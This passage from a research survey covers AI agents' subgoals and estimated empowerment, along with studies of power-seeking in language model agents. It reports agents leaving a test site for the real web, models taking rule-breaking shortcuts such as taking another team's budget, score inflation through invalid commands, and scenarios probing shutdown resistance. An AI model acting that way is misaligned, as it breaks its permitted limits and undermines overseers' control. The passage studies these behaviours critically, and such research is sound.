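The old code stays active when β is near 0 and gives way to the new one when β is near 1, so β works much like an option's stopping rule. The training objective did not explicitly penalise frequent switching, yet β stayed near 0 for long stretches and jumped towards 1 when the expert changed destination. Each code produced a long action, such as going to the blue place.

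These actions also helped with new tasks. A policy that learned to choose among the codes solved longer sequences of colours in unfamiliar orders, with a single reward at the end. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which varied one action at a time, started with roughly a one in a million chance of success and learned nothing in a million episodes. Freezing the first model was essential, because when Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the metacontroller usually switched only once, at the start, much like an option that lasts for a whole task.

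The long actions correspond to the destinations that the designers gave the experts. They recur across tasks because the designers built every task from the same colours. This is good evidence that a sequence model can recover the subgoals behind the behaviour it learns from, but it doesn't show that any of those subgoals would help with most goals. A language model might similarly represent the aims of the people whose writing it learned from. Kobayashi and colleagues trained their models only on the recordings, so they didn't test this.

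### Estimating empowerment from text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measure effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual choices carry about the future. If the agent takes action a in state s and is in state s\* a random number of steps later, the action's score is the average over s\* of

log₂ [P(s\* | s, a) / P(s\* | s)].

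The agent's empowerment is the average of this quantity over all its states and actions. Suppose an agent on a home page chooses with equal probability among four links, each leading to a different part of the site, where it then stays. Knowing which link it clicked makes its final page four times as likely, so its empowerment there is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the same as for four skills that lead to four different corners.

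Counting states doesn't work well with text, because many different sentences can describe the same state. EELMA, the program Song and colleagues built, uses a pretrained text model to turn each observation and action into 32 numbers. It then learns to pick the true later observation from a set that includes observations from other runs. It learns to do this both from the current observation alone and from the current observation and action together. Its estimate of empowerment is how much knowing the action raises the true observation's score, on average.

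Song and colleagues checked the method on two text games where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The games were a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three rods. The estimates ranked the states much as the direct calculation did, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. An agent shut in by fixed boxes had very little empowerment, and one that could move the boxes had the most, which agrees with Klyubin and colleagues' result for a pushable box.

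Song and colleagues describe EELMA as robust to reworded observations, but their Tower of Hanoi results are mixed. In one comparison, rewording cut the average empowerment estimate from 0.22 to 0.03 bits, while the directly calculated value was 0.30 bits.

### Empowerment and task success

Song and colleagues expected empowerment to track general ability because of a theorem that assumes, among other things, that rewards are spread evenly over states. To test this in more realistic conditions, they used WebArena, a set of browsing tasks on websites modelled on real ones. The agents were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B, all from 2024 or early 2025.

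Empowerment rose with discounted reward on a code-hosting site, a forum and a shop's administration pages, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shop's public pages showed no clear relationship, and Song and colleagues suggest that the tasks there depend more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. With all four sites combined, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had weaker correlations with reward.

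The result also depends on how success is measured, since discounted reward is lower when success takes longer. On the forum, o3 completed 17% of its tasks, GPT-4o 14% and GPT-4o-mini 5%, yet o3 had the lowest estimated empowerment of the three. With only four models per site, one case like this can affect the result considerably.

Agents can also score highly on estimated empowerment by producing variety that doesn't help them. In about 40% of its forum runs, Qwen left the test site for outside pages, most often the real Reddit, which raised its estimated empowerment. Song and colleagues call this "jailbreaking", but they also say it reflects confusion between the copy and the real site. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, empowerment and reward both rose with model size on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3% to 7% of the time, the smaller models had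 more empowerment because they invented invalid commands, and the resulting error messages were varied enough to count as different futures.

A high score therefore shows that an agent's choices make a predictable difference to what it observes later. This is often part of being capable, but the agent may be controlling the wrong things. The score is even weaker evidence about the agent's motive. In the example with four links, suppose a user assigns one of four tasks at random and the agent always clicks the right link. This obedient agent scores the same 2 bits as one that explores for its own reasons, because EELMA doesn't take the assigned task into account.

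### Gaining access

Song and colleagues studied logging in separately, because a successful login gives an agent control over more of a site. They changed the shop's administration tasks so that the agent had to find and enter a username and password. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in during 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never did, and neither did GPT-4o without memory, in a smaller test of 20 runs.

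Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid attempts. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure includes estimation error. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a correct username doesn't let the agent log in without the password.

Successful login attempts thus score well above failed ones, but Song and colleagues don't rank logins against every other kind of action. In the ordinary version of these tasks, where the agent starts logged in, GPT-4o averaged 0.46 bits over all its actions. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but these figures are not evidence that logging in scores highest.

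The score also doesn't measure access. Suppose an agent logs in successfully three times out of four and otherwise locks itself out for good. Logging in scores log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42 bits, while the lockout scores log₂(1/0.25) = 2 bits because it is rarer and changes the future just as reliably. A monitor based on this score could flag important moments, but a person would still have to check whether the agent had gained or lost control.

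The tasks required access to the administration pages, and the standard instructions included the location of the login details, so the logins are not evidence of power-seeking. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment doesn't necessarily mean an agent seeks power. A more relevant test would be to give the agent tasks that need only the public pages and count how often it logs in anyway.

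### Direct tests of behaviour

Other researchers test whether language models acquire resources, avoid shutdown or deceive people when this would help with a task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven workplace computing tasks, each with an approved route and a shortcut that broke the rules in most versions, such as taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of these cases. Blocking the approved route raised the rate from 1.9% to 17.6%. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, making it useless lowered the rate by 7.6 percentage points, which suggests that models took it partly because it was useful. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson,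 2026) followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, through its training, using 76 written scenarios from a 2025 benchmark called InstrumentalEval. The share of answers judged to show instrumental behaviour was 25.0% before preference training and reinforcement learning, 46.1% early in reinforcement learning and 11.8% at the end, although two automated judges agreed on only 55% of the answers at the peak. A common objection to such scenarios is that the prompts suggest the behaviour. One prompt asks the model to include steps that people might not immediately notice, and another warns that its boss may replace it. Alparslan and colleagues found that differences in framing explained only about 15% of the variation in scores, but this check can't detect a suggestion that all the prompts share. *Instrumental Choices* avoided such hints in its basic tasks, partly because a later analysis of a 2025 experiment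 had attributed much of the shutdown resistance to ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording.
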